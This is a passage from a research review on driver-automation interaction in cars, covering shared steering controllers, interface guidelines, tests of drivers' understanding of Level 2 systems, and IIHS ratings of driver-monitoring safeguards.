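Cars on sale handle disagreement between driver and automation more crudely. Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) explain in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* that manufacturers keep the stiffness of the steering assistance low so that drivers can steer against it, which makes lane centring weak in bends. If the driver pushes harder than a set threshold, the assistance switches off until the force drops.

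Nakade and colleagues, from the Swiss university EPFL and the Japanese steering manufacturer JTEKT, propose a controller with three functions:

1. *Interaction*: a sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and a computer model of a steering system converts that force into an angle. The controller adds the angle to its own target and steers accurately to the sum. The car can therefore follow its path closely when nobody is pushing, yet still yield when somebody does.
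2. *Arbitration*: the controller estimates how firmly the driver is steering and adjusts its own stiffness by a rule chosen beforehand. Under "collaboration" it softens as the driver firms up. Under "competition" it stiffens, if necessary until the driver cannot move the car off its path.
3. *Inclusion*: if the driver's deviation is large and lasts long enough, the controller changes its planned path to match. After a lane change it follows the new lane instead of pulling the car back to the old one.

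Inclusion deals most directly with the problem of a wrong target, because it lets the target move. Five people tried versions of the controller in a test car, making double lane changes at 60 km/h. Steering took much less effort when inclusion was active, and was smoothest when the controller combined inclusion with collaboration. The trial shows that the controller works in a real car, but with only five drivers and no hazards, it provides little evidence about safety.

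The controller also does not settle whether the driver or the automation should have final authority. Competition amounts to hard protection, while collaboration leaves the decision to the driver. Nakade and colleagues assume that a higher-level controller will choose between them, but they do not design one. Their system also resumes steering whenever the driver lets go, which they consider suitable for Level 3 and above but risky at Level 2, where it might encourage drivers to stop paying attention.

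### Better lane keeping at a higher speed

Most studies of haptic guidance have fixed the car's speed, so they could not show whether drivers go faster when they have it. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) let 24 people choose their own speed in a simulator and told them to drive normally and hit as few cones as possible. The lane was 2.2 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, which left 20 centimetres between the car and the cones on each side.

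Everyone drove the 13.9-kilometre road four times: unaided, with continuous guidance, with guidance that faded out between 125 and 130 km/h, and with guidance that came on only when the car was about to stray more than 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane.

| | Unaided | Continuous | Fades out at high speed | Only when straying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
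| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Workload reported by drivers (0–100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

Continuous guidance halved the time drivers spent outside the lane, with an average torque of only 0.21 newton metres. But drivers went about 7 km/h faster, a clear case of behavioural adaptation that adds about 15% to the car's energy in a crash. Melman and colleagues point out that drivers with continuous guidance still had more time before they would cross the edge of the lane than unaided drivers had, which offset some of the risk of the extra speed. This benefit lasts only while the guidance works. In an earlier Delft experiment, drivers swerved dangerously from side to side when it failed just before a bend.

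The version that faded out kept the whole benefit and removed the speeding. Fourteen of the 24 drivers never reached 125 km/h with it, so the prospect of losing the guidance seems to have been enough to deter them. They knew it would fade because the experimenters had explained the system and had them drive above 130 km/h in practice. A buyer who has never felt the guidance disappear might not hold back. The evidence for the version that helped only straying drivers is weaker, since average speed with it did not differ significantly from average speed with continuous guidance or with none.

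Haptic guidance may also help drivers avoid obstacles. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment by Mulder and Abbink (2011) in which drivers 1.4 seconds from an obstacle hit it in 15.2% of cases with guidance and 21.2% without.

### Is it better than ordinary lane centring?

Abbink and colleagues conceded in 2011 that researchers had mostly compared haptic guidance with unaided driving, and had assumed that the automation providing the guidance was perfect. A carmaker needs to know whether haptic guidance works better than a Level 2 system that gives the driver full control of the steering when they turn the wheel. Two later simulator studies tested this.

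Marcano, Tango and colleagues (2022), in *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?*, had 13 people overtake a lorry on a two-way road with oncoming traffic. The ordinary system switched off when the driver applied more than 3 newton metres of steering torque. If there was not enough time to overtake, the shared system pushed back against the driver's steering in proportion to the risk of collision, and it resumed automatically once the car was back in its lane. Drivers were safer with the shared system and preferred it. However, it also had a display that showed its limits and when it needed the driver's help, and it reacted to oncoming vehicles, which the ordinary system did not do during the overtake. The trial therefore did not test shared steering on its own.

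George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, isolated the steering better by fixing the speed at 50 km/h and removing the pedals. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower vehicles. In every automated drive, the system was set to follow a path that would hit a motorcyclist, and it gave no warning. In half of these drives, the driver and the system steered together. In the other half, the system gave up the steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres and began to take it back after the driver had eased off for a second.

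With shared steering, drivers responded sooner, used less peak force and kept more time between themselves and the motorcyclist. The difference in response time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but the researchers timed the response differently in the two modes. For shared steering they used the moment driver and system began to push against each other, and for the other mode the moment authority passed to the driver. The time margin to the motorcyclist doesn't have this problem, and shared steering had a modest advantage there of 0.35 standard deviations.

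Drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to how they drove. Those who responded more slowly to the failure said they had more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. Drivers who had to push harder against the system were less likely to feel that it understood them. Some said shared steering gave them more control, but one felt less responsible when the wheel forced a move.

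These drivers had been told that the automation might cause collisions, and they spent about 14 minutes in the main drives, whereas a car owner may go for months without a fault. Much of the evidence also comes from one research group, since Abbink worked on both this study and the one by Melman and colleagues. Replication by other groups would strengthen it.

### What owners say they would do

Some cars already allow a mild form of shared steering. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, call lane centring *cooperative* if it stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist worked this way when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed owners of cars with Level 2 systems between August 2023 and March 2024. Tesla's Autopilot and General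 Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car when the driver steered.

The 1,260 owners watched videos filmed from a car like their own with its system switched on. In one, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer that was touching the lane line. In another, the pickup had first swerved in and out of its lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48% less likely beside the swerving one. There was no real difference between the two groups on an empty road. Owners of cooperative systems were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer towards one side of the lane, depending on the video.

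The effect is smaller in absolute terms than it appears from the relative figures. Beside the steady pickup, about 9% of owners of non-cooperative systems said they would keep their hands off the wheel, against 5% or 6% of other owners. Beside the swerving pickup, the shares were about 10% and 5%. The 40% also has a wide margin of error, from 9% to 61%. Most important, participants watched a video and said what they would do, and nobody observed them driving.

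The pattern is consistent across both types of system. Among systems that allow hands-free driving, Ford owners were less likely than General Motors owners to keep their hands off the wheel. Among systems that require hands on the wheel, Nissan owners were less likely than Tesla owners to keep their hands off. Mueller and colleagues also adjusted for how often people normally drove hands-free, but Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in ways that no adjustment captures.

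Owners' knowledge of the design cannot explain the difference, because most owners in all four groups believed that their system stayed on when they steered. Mueller suggests in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that drivers may intervene less if they have to keep switching the system back on. In each group, 66% to 76% of owners preferred to let the system handle things, and only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved.

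### Hands on the wheel or hands off?

Shared steering requires hands on the wheel, whereas hands-off highway systems do not. Keeping hands on the wheel clearly helps when there is a sudden steering fault. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers whose hands were already on the wheel steered sooner and made smaller corrections when the system failed. Hands-free drivers also drifted further from the lane centre while intervening.

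Keeping hands on the wheel helps much less if the driver does not expect to have to act. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn had people drive on a test track for half an hour with a highly reliable system, until the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal an object in their path. Requiring hands on the wheel did not prevent collisions or make drivers respond earlier. Drivers who trusted the system highly responded late and crashed, while those who trusted it little responded appropriately. Similarly, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers in a month-long road study were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than when driving unaided. Some did so while still obeying its attention reminders.

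Neither study tested drivers who were steering continuously, though, which is different from touching the wheel. Motorways offer little chance to steer continuously, because they are mostly straight and need only tiny corrections for long periods. The benefits that Melman and colleagues measured came from a narrow, winding lane where steering was hard work.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel also does not ensure that they do. In the IIHS survey, 81% of Tesla owners and about two-thirds of Nissan owners said they drove hands-free at least sometimes, although both systems required hands on the wheel. Designers might therefore do better to let drivers take their hands off while a camera checks their eyes, and to make it easy for them to steer along with the system. BlueCruise partly does this by staying on when the driver steers. Some manufacturers also make the wheel resist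 firmly at first and then give way quickly, so that a driver returning from hands-free driving takes over smoothly. Others make it resist so strongly that owners complain of the system "fighting" them, and Mueller and colleagues say it is still unclear how to set the resistance so that drivers feel the system is cooperating.

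## What should the car tell the driver, and do drivers understand it?

A driver can feel through the steering wheel that the car is steering toward a different path. The wheel is much worse at conveying that the camera has lost the lane markings or that the cruise control is following the wrong vehicle, so displays, symbols and sounds have to communicate this. Engineers call all these channels, along with the pedals and the car's own movements, the human–machine interface, or simply the interface. Billings wanted automation to keep its operator informed at all times, and several frameworks now try to specify what that means in a car.

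### Six principles for displays and sounds

*How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) proposed six principles and compared cars then on sale against them. It recommended signals that drivers can respond to by habit or a simple rule, because reasoning takes too long. The examples in the table follow its recommendations.

| Principle | A display or sound that would satisfy it |
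|---|---|
| Show what the car can do and what it is doing | A steering symbol that the driver can read in one glance, and a sound whenever the steering switches off |
| Encourage calibrated trust | Lane lines that change colour when the camera loses them, with a warning early enough to act on |
| Keep attention at the right level | Warnings that grow more intrusive if the driver's hands leave the wheel |
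| Minimise surprises | A countdown, with the reason, before a Level 3 car reaches the end of the road it can handle |
| Reduce uncertainty and stress | An image on the windscreen of the path the car is about to take |
| Be easy to use | The same symbol for lane centring in every make of car |

Many cars did badly on the first principle. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, the steering symbol turned from green to grey when the steering assistance was on but not working properly. Some cars made no sound when the automation switched itself off. A driver who was watching the road, as a Level 2 driver must, might not notice the change until the car began to drift.

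A display that builds a driver's trust can also distract them. Tesla's screen showed the surrounding vehicles, their lanes and the type of road markings, which can reassure a driver who wonders what the car has detected. But drivers have to look away from the road to study the screen, and can hardly spot what is missing from it. Carsten and Martens think this kind of display suits Levels 3 and 4 better. They want a Level 2 car to show very little, preferably on a head-up display, which projects an image onto the windscreen. Marking only the vehicle that the cruise control is following would fit this advice. It would also deal with Inagaki's complaint that the dashboard symbol does not show which vehicle that is.

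Carsten and Martens distinguish two kinds of surprise. In one, the car fails to do something the driver expected, such as moving off when the vehicle in front does. In the other, it does something the driver did not expect, such as speeding up on a motorway exit because there is no longer a vehicle ahead. The second kind can be dangerous. Better technology makes such surprises rarer, but it also makes them worse, because drivers who trust a reliable system pay less attention and react later.

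The best evidence for the last principle is Fiat Chrysler's 2016 recall of more than a million vehicles whose electronic gear selector looked conventional but moved in an unfamiliar way. Some drivers believed they had put the car in Park when they had not. Controls for driving automation have no conventional layout. Each manufacturer has its own symbols and switches, and someone who rents a car may have to learn them on the road.

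### Sixty guidelines and the American guidance

Souman, van Weperen and colleagues (2021), in *Human Factors Guidelines report 4*, compiled a longer list for the Dutch road authority, Rijkswaterstaat. They drew on five earlier documents, one of them a set of aviation guidelines by Billings. The sixty guidelines form a hierarchy based on what a system does for the driver:

| Function | What it covers | Example |
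|---|---|---|
| Basic | Any display or control | Use no more than five colours, besides black and white, for system states |
| Information | Messages to a driver in full control | Present information neither too late nor too early |
| Warning | Messages that require action | Send urgent messages through more than one sense |
| Assistance | The car does part of the driving and the driver supervises | Display the state of the system continuously |
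| Automation | The car is responsible for the driving task | Show at all times whether the car or the driver is responsible |

A guideline for one function also applies to the functions below it in the table. Adaptive cruise control, for example, has to follow the information guidelines when it shows that it is on, the warning guidelines when it reaches a limit, and the assistance guidelines while it controls the speed. Souman and colleagues chose functions over SAE levels because a single system can inform, warn and assist.

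Several of the guidelines come from the design guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 that Campbell and colleagues wrote for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in 2018. In the form that Souman and colleagues give them, these ask designers to:

- help the driver build an accurate mental model, through both design and training;
- encourage as much supervision as the level of automation requires;
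- acknowledge a driver's request to switch the automation on, and show how far the transfer of control has got;
- announce in good time that the driver must take control, and how urgent it is;
- make the interaction collaborative, as when lane centring communicates through a wheel that the driver is also holding.

For cars at Level 3 and above, NHTSA has also listed five things the interface should at minimum be able to indicate: that the automation is working properly, is switched on, is unavailable, has a fault, or needs the driver to take over. The list does not include the driver's duty to watch the road, because the system watches it at those levels. At Level 2, that duty is the most important thing to convey.

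### Turning a guideline into a test

Souman and colleagues want every system to make clear what role it expects of the driver, but their recommendation does not include a standard for how clear it must be. Schömig, Kremer and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*. They work at BMW and at WIVW, a traffic research institute in Würzburg, and their procedure tests Level 2 interfaces in a driving simulator while the design is still a prototype.

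They started from NHTSA's five items and a set of principles from the American carmakers' association, and arrived at seven requirements. The first is that drivers understand that they have full responsibility for the driving. The others are that drivers understand when the system is working fully, partly or not at all, when they cannot switch it on, how their own inputs affect it, and what its attention warnings mean. The test of the first requirement runs like this:

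1. The experimenter says that the car may have a Level 1, Level 2 or Level 3 system, and explains what each does. Drivers repeat this in their own words, so that the experimenter can correct misunderstandings.
2. Drivers use the system without interruption. The experimenter notes whether they trigger warnings by taking their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.
3. In an interview, drivers say which kind of system they had and explain any such behaviour. It counts as a failure only if they misunderstood the rules. Curiosity about what would happen does not count.
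4. On a second drive, the experimenter puts the system into particular states and asks, for instance, whether the driver must keep both hands on the wheel, and which part of the display shows it.

These steps yield four criteria: the driver's behaviour on the first drive, their description in the interview, their answers about watching the road, and their answers about holding the wheel. A driver who misses any one fails the requirement. If fewer than 5% of drivers fail, the interface raises no concerns. If 5% to 15% fail, the designers should revise it, and if more than 15% fail, they must revise it.

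In a trial, 16 drivers used a sparse display with little more than a road and a steering-wheel symbol, and 16 used a fuller one that also stated the driver's duties in text, icons and speech. Both systems had a hands-on mode and a hands-off mode. With the sparse display, half the drivers triggered warnings because they did not know they had to hold the wheel, and ten said on the second drive that they could let go of it in hands-on mode. Six said they did not have to supervise the car in hands-off mode. Altogether, 88% failed at least one criterion, even though the experimenter had explained the levels of automation to them minutes earlier. The trial does not show whether text, icons or speech helped most, because the fuller display added all three at once.

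Schömig and colleagues recommend testing each design with at least 20 drivers, a number they calculated by assuming that none of them fails. If 15% of all drivers would misunderstand an interface, the chance that 20 drivers picked at random all understand it is about 4%, so a test with no failures is good evidence that the true rate is below 15%. But the pass rule also allows three failures among 20 drivers, or 15%, which counts as a minor concern. An interface that a quarter of all drivers misunderstand would produce three or fewer failures in about 23% of tests. In their own trial, they treated three failures among 16 drivers as within the limit, although that is 19%.

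The procedure covers only about the first two hours of using a system. Schömig and colleagues say that it does not assess safety and cannot show how understanding changes with longer use. It is still a large improvement on telling designers to be clear, because it gives them a test that a design can fail.

### What do drivers understand?

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It is a review of 59 studies of Level 2 by the National Centre for Social Research. The researchers searched academic databases for work with data from 2017 onwards and found 6,210 papers. They used a language model to remove 1,003 irrelevant ones, a researcher checked a selection of its decisions, and people screened the rest. Of the 102 papers that qualified, they chose 59, giving priority to studies on real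 roads. Thirty used real cars, 21 used simulators and eight were surveys. Of the 59, 27 were American and only one was British.

Drivers varied in how well they understood their own responsibility. In a French simulator study of Renault employees, many drivers assumed that the car was fully in control and that they had become passengers. They felt more responsible with their hands on the wheel. Tesla drivers in two other studies knew that they had to keep monitoring the road. In one, a survey of owners and non-owners, respondents' average agreement with this was 3.87 on a five-point scale, but about 20% thought they could take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on.

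They knew much less about the system's limits. Only 9% of the more than 700 people in that survey knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Drivers in other studies believed that adaptive cruise control responds to traffic lights, or that their car could cope with severe weather. In the Renault study, 38% of the hands-on group did not know that the system could switch itself off, and ignored or misread the signal that it had done so. Two studies found that drivers rated their own understanding highly but did badly when tested, though a Chinese study found that drivers' ratings and test results were broadly consistent.

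No single percentage describes drivers in general, because these results come from different cars, countries and questions, and many of the samples were small or drawn from university and company staff. It is still plausible that most people can learn that they must watch the road, but knowing this is of limited use if they expect the car to detect pedestrians.

Of the 14 studies that measured drivers' workload, most found that Level 2 made little or no difference, while some found that it made driving more demanding and others less. The disagreement comes partly from how researchers measured workload. Three of the four studies that found a lower workload relied on what drivers reported, while two of the three that found a higher one used measures such as heart rate or reaction time. In one Dutch experiment, drivers felt that their workload was the same or lower, while the objective measures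 showed that it had risen. Road conditions also matter, as six weeks of practice reduced workload on simple roads but not on a winding mountain highway.

This makes two of Souman and colleagues' guidelines harder to apply, one against overloading drivers and one against leaving them with too little to do. An extra message might help a bored driver on a straight motorway but distract the same driver on a mountain road. The car would have to detect which situation it was in, and drivers' impressions would be a poor guide for designers testing it.

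The Department for Transport warns policymakers against relying too heavily on these findings for newer systems. Driver Controlled Assistance Systems, the regulators' term for advanced Level 2, can steer and control speed for long periods. Some also carry out *system-initiated manoeuvres*, such as changing lanes without asking, while the driver remains responsible. The driver then has to work out what the car is about to do and whether it is doing it properly. In one experiment in the review, the car leaned slightly to signal an upcoming lane change. Drivers on a test track found this useful, and two seconds' notice suited them. This is promising, but it does not show whether drivers would use those two seconds to check the mirror.

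### Several modes in one car

When a car has more than one level of automation, the driver also has to know which one is active. Kim (2024) studied this on the road in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology. Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo XC90 around Gothenburg for about 45 minutes and could choose manual driving, Level 2 or, on some stretches, Level 3. A second driver hidden in the back seat simulated Level 3, using a technique that researchers call Wizard of Oz.

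Sixteen drivers tried two displays designed to reduce mode confusion. One showed only what the driver needed at that moment. The other showed, in every mode, when the driver could use the system, what the car could do, and what the driver had to do. Eleven drivers preferred the second display, mostly because it gave them more information about the mode.

Neither design solved the problem. Drivers switched Level 2 off without meaning to, made mistakes when moving into or out of Level 3, and tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable. Some were also confused about the mode after taking control back from Level 3. The car then returned to manual driving, but a driver who had been using Level 2 beforehand could easily expect it to resume. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, the journal version of the study, attribute such errors to a basic limitation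 of systems with several modes, which is that drivers find it hard to tell the modes apart. The study of sixteen drivers is too small to show how common each error is, but it does show that a careful display does not eliminate such errors.

In a separate online survey, Kim described various ways a driver might intervene and asked who would be driving after each one. No single answer dominated. When drivers' expectations differ like this, a designer cannot make the car's logic match them all.

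Fjollë Novakazi, who worked on the Gothenburg study and designed the second display's framework, has also examined how drivers perceive modes. *Levels of what?* found that drivers described automation by the context, such as the type of road and the traffic, by what the car could do, and by what they themselves had to do, rather than as a ladder of levels. In an American road study by Novakazi and colleagues that compared Level 2 with Level 4, only 10% of participants correctly understood both the modes and who was responsible in each. In *Design for Perception* (2023), Novakazi drew on four such studies to build a conceptual model and a toolkit for designers, developing the toolkit with designers in the car industry.

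Carsten and Martens had similarly concluded that telling drivers the SAE level would not help, because the levels do not show which functions are on. Kim cites a Level 3 simulator study that supports this. In it, drivers who moved up and down between levels were confused about which mode the car was in twice as often as drivers who switched steering and speed control on and off separately.

### Where the guidelines leave designers to choose

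Hentati, Jackson and Moldovan used the sixty guidelines as the starting point for two European projects, and their 2026 vehicle safety conference paper, *Human-Centered Design approach for Connected, Cooperative, and Automated Mobility*, documents how much the guidelines leave open. For example, "not too late, not too early" gives no specific time, and the right time for an experienced driver may be too late for a novice or an older person. Hentati and colleagues' example of a rule that an engineer could check is that the car must report within half a second that lane keeping has gone into standby because it has lost the lane markings. Souman and colleagues acknowledge that some of their guidelines are open to interpretation and suggest writing a specific set for each system.

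Some of the advice conflicts, and numbers would not resolve this. Souman and colleagues say that the driver's use of the pedals and wheel must always take priority while the driver is responsible. Carsten and Martens say that a car may need to limit or ignore a driver's action if it knows the action will lead to danger. This is the same dispute as the one over hard protection, and in such cases a designer cannot follow both lists. Both lists call for standard symbols, but some researchers in the UK review warn that full standardisation would hold back better designs. A reasonable compromise would be to standardise the few signals that matter most in an unfamiliar car, such as the sound for "the steering has stopped", and leave the rest to manufacturers.

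Some of the guidelines set a goal more than they specify a design. One is that an assistance system should not reduce the driver's attention to driving, but most of the evidence in the UK review shows that Level 2 does reduce it. A designer could follow every guideline about colours and sounds and still fail to meet this one.

The largest gap is that few researchers have compared how people drive a car that follows a whole set of guidelines with how they drive one that does not, although many single displays and warnings have been tested. The trial by Schömig and colleagues comes close, but it measured understanding rather than driving. In Kim's simulator experiments, announcing the car's manoeuvres by sound raised drivers' trust and acceptance, but higher trust is an improvement only if drivers had trusted the car too little before. Hentati and colleagues plan interviews and repeated user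 tests but have no results yet. They also warn that very exact rules could push manufacturers towards generic interfaces that pass the test without suiting anyone in particular.

### Would teaching owners help?

Instruction might cover anything displays cannot explain, but results so far are discouraging for the usual method, the owner's manual. Two of the surveys in the UK review found that owners of Level 2 cars knew no more about the systems than people who had never owned one. Every question in the Tesla survey came from the manuals. The researchers suspected that the manuals were too long and that dealers explained too little.

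Drivers learn some things better by driving the car. In one study, people who had driven a Level 2 car on the road trusted it less afterwards to handle rain, night driving or a deer in the road, although they had not encountered all of these on the drive. Their trust had probably become better calibrated. Longer experience can have the opposite effect. Tesla drivers who had used Autopilot for longer trusted it more, and the researchers concluded that some of this was overtrust. A driver who sees no faults for months learns that the system works, and a rare failure may come too late to correct that belief.

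The content of instruction probably matters as much as the amount. DeGuzman and Donmez, whose surveys the Department for Transport includes, argue that nobody can memorise every limitation and recall the right one while driving. They would teach drivers that the system makes mistakes and that catching them is the driver's job. This is more realistic than teaching a list of limitations, but drivers still have to notice the mistakes. The Tsukuba drivers who stopped crashing after a month of training had far more teaching than any buyer gets, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

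Instruction can also go out of date when a manufacturer changes the system through a software update. Souman and colleagues' first principle is that people should be able to use a system safely without training or a manual, although their fifth relies on training to help build the driver's mental model. A short supervised drive at the dealer's would be a sensible supplement, covering what the driver must do and the sights and sounds that show the system has stopped. But a car that can stop steering with only a change of colour on the dashboard needs a better warning, even if its owner knows the manual well.

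## How can the car keep the driver attentive?

Even the clearest signal that the steering has stopped comes too late for a driver who is reading a message. A Level 2 driver has to be watching before anything goes wrong, possibly for hours, with little to steer and usually nothing to correct. People do this badly. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching came from laboratory work, but Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024), in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, similarly note that drivers freed from some of their tasks can become less vigilant. Experience makes the problem worse, because a driver who looks at a phone for ten seconds on a motorway nearly always looks up to find that nothing has happened.

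Frameworks propose four main remedies:

- Driver monitoring: sensors check whether the driver is watching the road or holding the wheel.
- Escalating reminders: the car starts with a light or a message, then adds sounds, vibration or a tug of the brakes.
- Lockouts: a driver who ignores the reminders loses the system for the rest of the trip.
- Limits on where the system works: the car offers hands-off driving, for instance, only on mapped motorways.

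Van Nes and colleagues also propose giving a bored driver something to do. Pi-Ruano and colleagues tested a mild version of this, in which the car read out the messages on electronic road signs during monotonous drives. They concluded that this may help drivers attend to both the road and the signs.

### What the sensors miss

No sensor measures attention directly. Each one measures something that usually goes with it:

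| Sensor | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering | A turning force on the wheel | Where the driver is looking, and hands that hold the wheel without turning it |
| Touch sensor in the rim | Hands on the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera that follows the head | Which way the face is pointing | Eyes that look down while the face points forward |
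| Camera that follows the eyes | Where the driver is looking | Whether the driver has understood what is there |

The torque sensor can be wrong in both directions. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab recorded a month of driving by 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which at the time relied only on a torque sensor. About half of its attention warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving the wheel enough for the sensor to detect. Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) described the same problem, and one found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

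Cameras come closer to measuring attention, and newer European approvals require them to track the driver's gaze. But a gaze tracker still needs rules for judging attention from eye positions, such as how long a look away is too long and whether several short ones add up. Because these rules can differ, two cars with the same camera can respond very differently to the same driver.

### The IIHS safeguards ratings

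The most detailed public test of these rules is IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), a protocol that rates Level 2 systems on seven criteria. Testers drive on a straight road in daylight, run most tests three times and count the worst result. Each criterion adds demerits to a total. A total of up to 9 is rated good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor.

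| Criterion | What earns a good rating | Demerits if good / acceptable / marginal / poor | Good ratings among the first 14 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects within 15 seconds that the eyes, head or hands are not where they should be | 0 / 5 / 15 / 30 | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or an emergency slowdown within 20 | 0 / 5 / 15 / 30 | 4 |
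| Emergency procedures | Starts slowing within 35 seconds, calls for help and locks the driver out | 0 / 5 / 15 / 30 | 1 |
| Automated lane change | The driver starts or confirms every lane change | 0 / – / – / 5 | 12 |
| Cruise control after a stop | Does not move off by itself after two minutes, or while the driver is looking away | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 | 7 |
| Cooperative steering | Lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane | 0 / 3 / 6 / 10 | 11 |
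| Safety features | Works only with the seat belt fastened and with emergency braking and lane-departure systems on | 0 / 10 / 30 / 50 | 3 |

IIHS rates driver monitoring as good if a system tracks the driver's eyes, head and hands, acceptable if it tracks two of them and marginal if it tracks one. A system gets credit for the eyes and head only if it also reacts when its camera cannot see the driver properly. No system met all these requirements. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), Ford's two came closest, but they did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. The Mercedes-Benz system had no camera facing the driver.

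*Attention reminders.* Lexus Teammate, a hands-off system, gave audible and visual warnings after four seconds of inattention and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Nissan's hands-on system took about 21 seconds to add a third kind of alert and so narrowly missed a good rating. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Even the standard for a good rating allows a lot of time for trouble to develop on a motorway, where a car at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres in 10 seconds.

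*Emergency procedures.* That car has travelled more than a kilometre by the time the slowdown must begin. IIHS reasons that a driver who ignores alerts for 35 seconds is either in distress or misusing the system. The lockout lasts until the driver switches the car off and on again, but the system must keep steering and controlling speed until the driver resumes control. Only General Motors' Super Cruise had all three procedures. Two Genesis systems and one Lexus system took no emergency action.

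The three driver-involvement criteria, which cover lane changes, moving off after a stop and cooperative steering, carry at most 20 demerits in total. Most systems did well on them. But Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving changed lanes without input from the driver, and the BMW system and both Tesla systems moved off again after a long stop or with the driver looking away.

The *safety features* criterion carries the most weight because IIHS sees little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, so it wants the automation to run only alongside equipment that does. The Volvo system switched off without an alert when the driver unbuckled. The Genesis systems failed all six tests.

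IIHS rated only Lexus Teammate acceptable overall. Super Cruise and Nissan's hands-on ProPILOT Assist were marginal, and the other 11 systems were poor. Adding up the demerits gives Teammate 21, Nissan's hands-on system 45 and Super Cruise 46. Nissan's hands-off system had 50 and missed a marginal rating by one point, while the worse of the Genesis systems had 143 out of a possible 160. These results depend on how the criteria are weighted. Ford's BlueCruise had 73 demerits, but 50 were for safety features. On the three criteria that deal with inattention, Teammate and both Ford systems tie for best with 20 each.

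Marking a car down heavily for letting an unbelted driver use lane centring is reasonable, but it makes the overall grade a poor guide to how well the car monitors its driver. The monitoring grade can also mislead. Super Cruise was rated poor for monitoring but good for reminders, although it has to detect an inattentive driver before it can remind one. The most likely explanation is the rule about the camera's view, under which a system can lose credit for tracking that otherwise works.

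IIHS expected rapid improvement, but its ratings page, *Partial automation safeguards*, covers only the same 14 systems, with the same results and none on a model newer than 2024. The Tesla ratings were for software that predates a December 2023 recall. The page also lists a maximum speed of 80 mph (129 km/h) among the requirements for a good rating, which the 2024 protocol does not test. Carmakers have little to gain from a better grade, at least in IIHS's own awards. The award conditions in IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash protection, headlights and crash prevention, but not the safeguards.

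### How drivers adapt to reminders

The protocol tests how a car responds to one long, scripted lapse by a tester. Real drivers learn how the reminders work and adapt their behaviour.

The 14 Tesla drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated because the driver was too slow, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip evidently did little to deter that driver.

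Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, but the rate of first reminders rose by 26%. Drivers also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing something else or driving with both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner after an alert stopped. They had learned how long they had before a reminder escalated, and some used that time to carry on with what they were doing.

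IIHS concludes that escalating reminders of several kinds change drivers' behaviour very effectively, but that the changed behaviour need not be attentive driving. The data support both conclusions. The effect on safety is less clear, because the lapses became more frequent but shorter. The sample was also small, and no comparison group received a different kind of reminder, so the study cannot show whether drivers would have learned something better with a camera.

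In the other month-long study, 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, compared the first two weeks with the last two, and driving with the system with driving without it. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so they analysed three groups:

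| Group | Drivers | Software | Distraction with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Original | Higher in the second half of the month than in the first |
| B | 10 | Improved lane centring | Higher in the second half of the month than in the first |
| C | 9 | Improved lane centring and attention reminders | High throughout, at more than 30% of the time |

Distraction here means activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. All three groups did these things more with Pilot Assist than without it. Groups A and B fit the usual account of behavioural adaptation, but Group C, which had the newer reminders, was distracted from the start.

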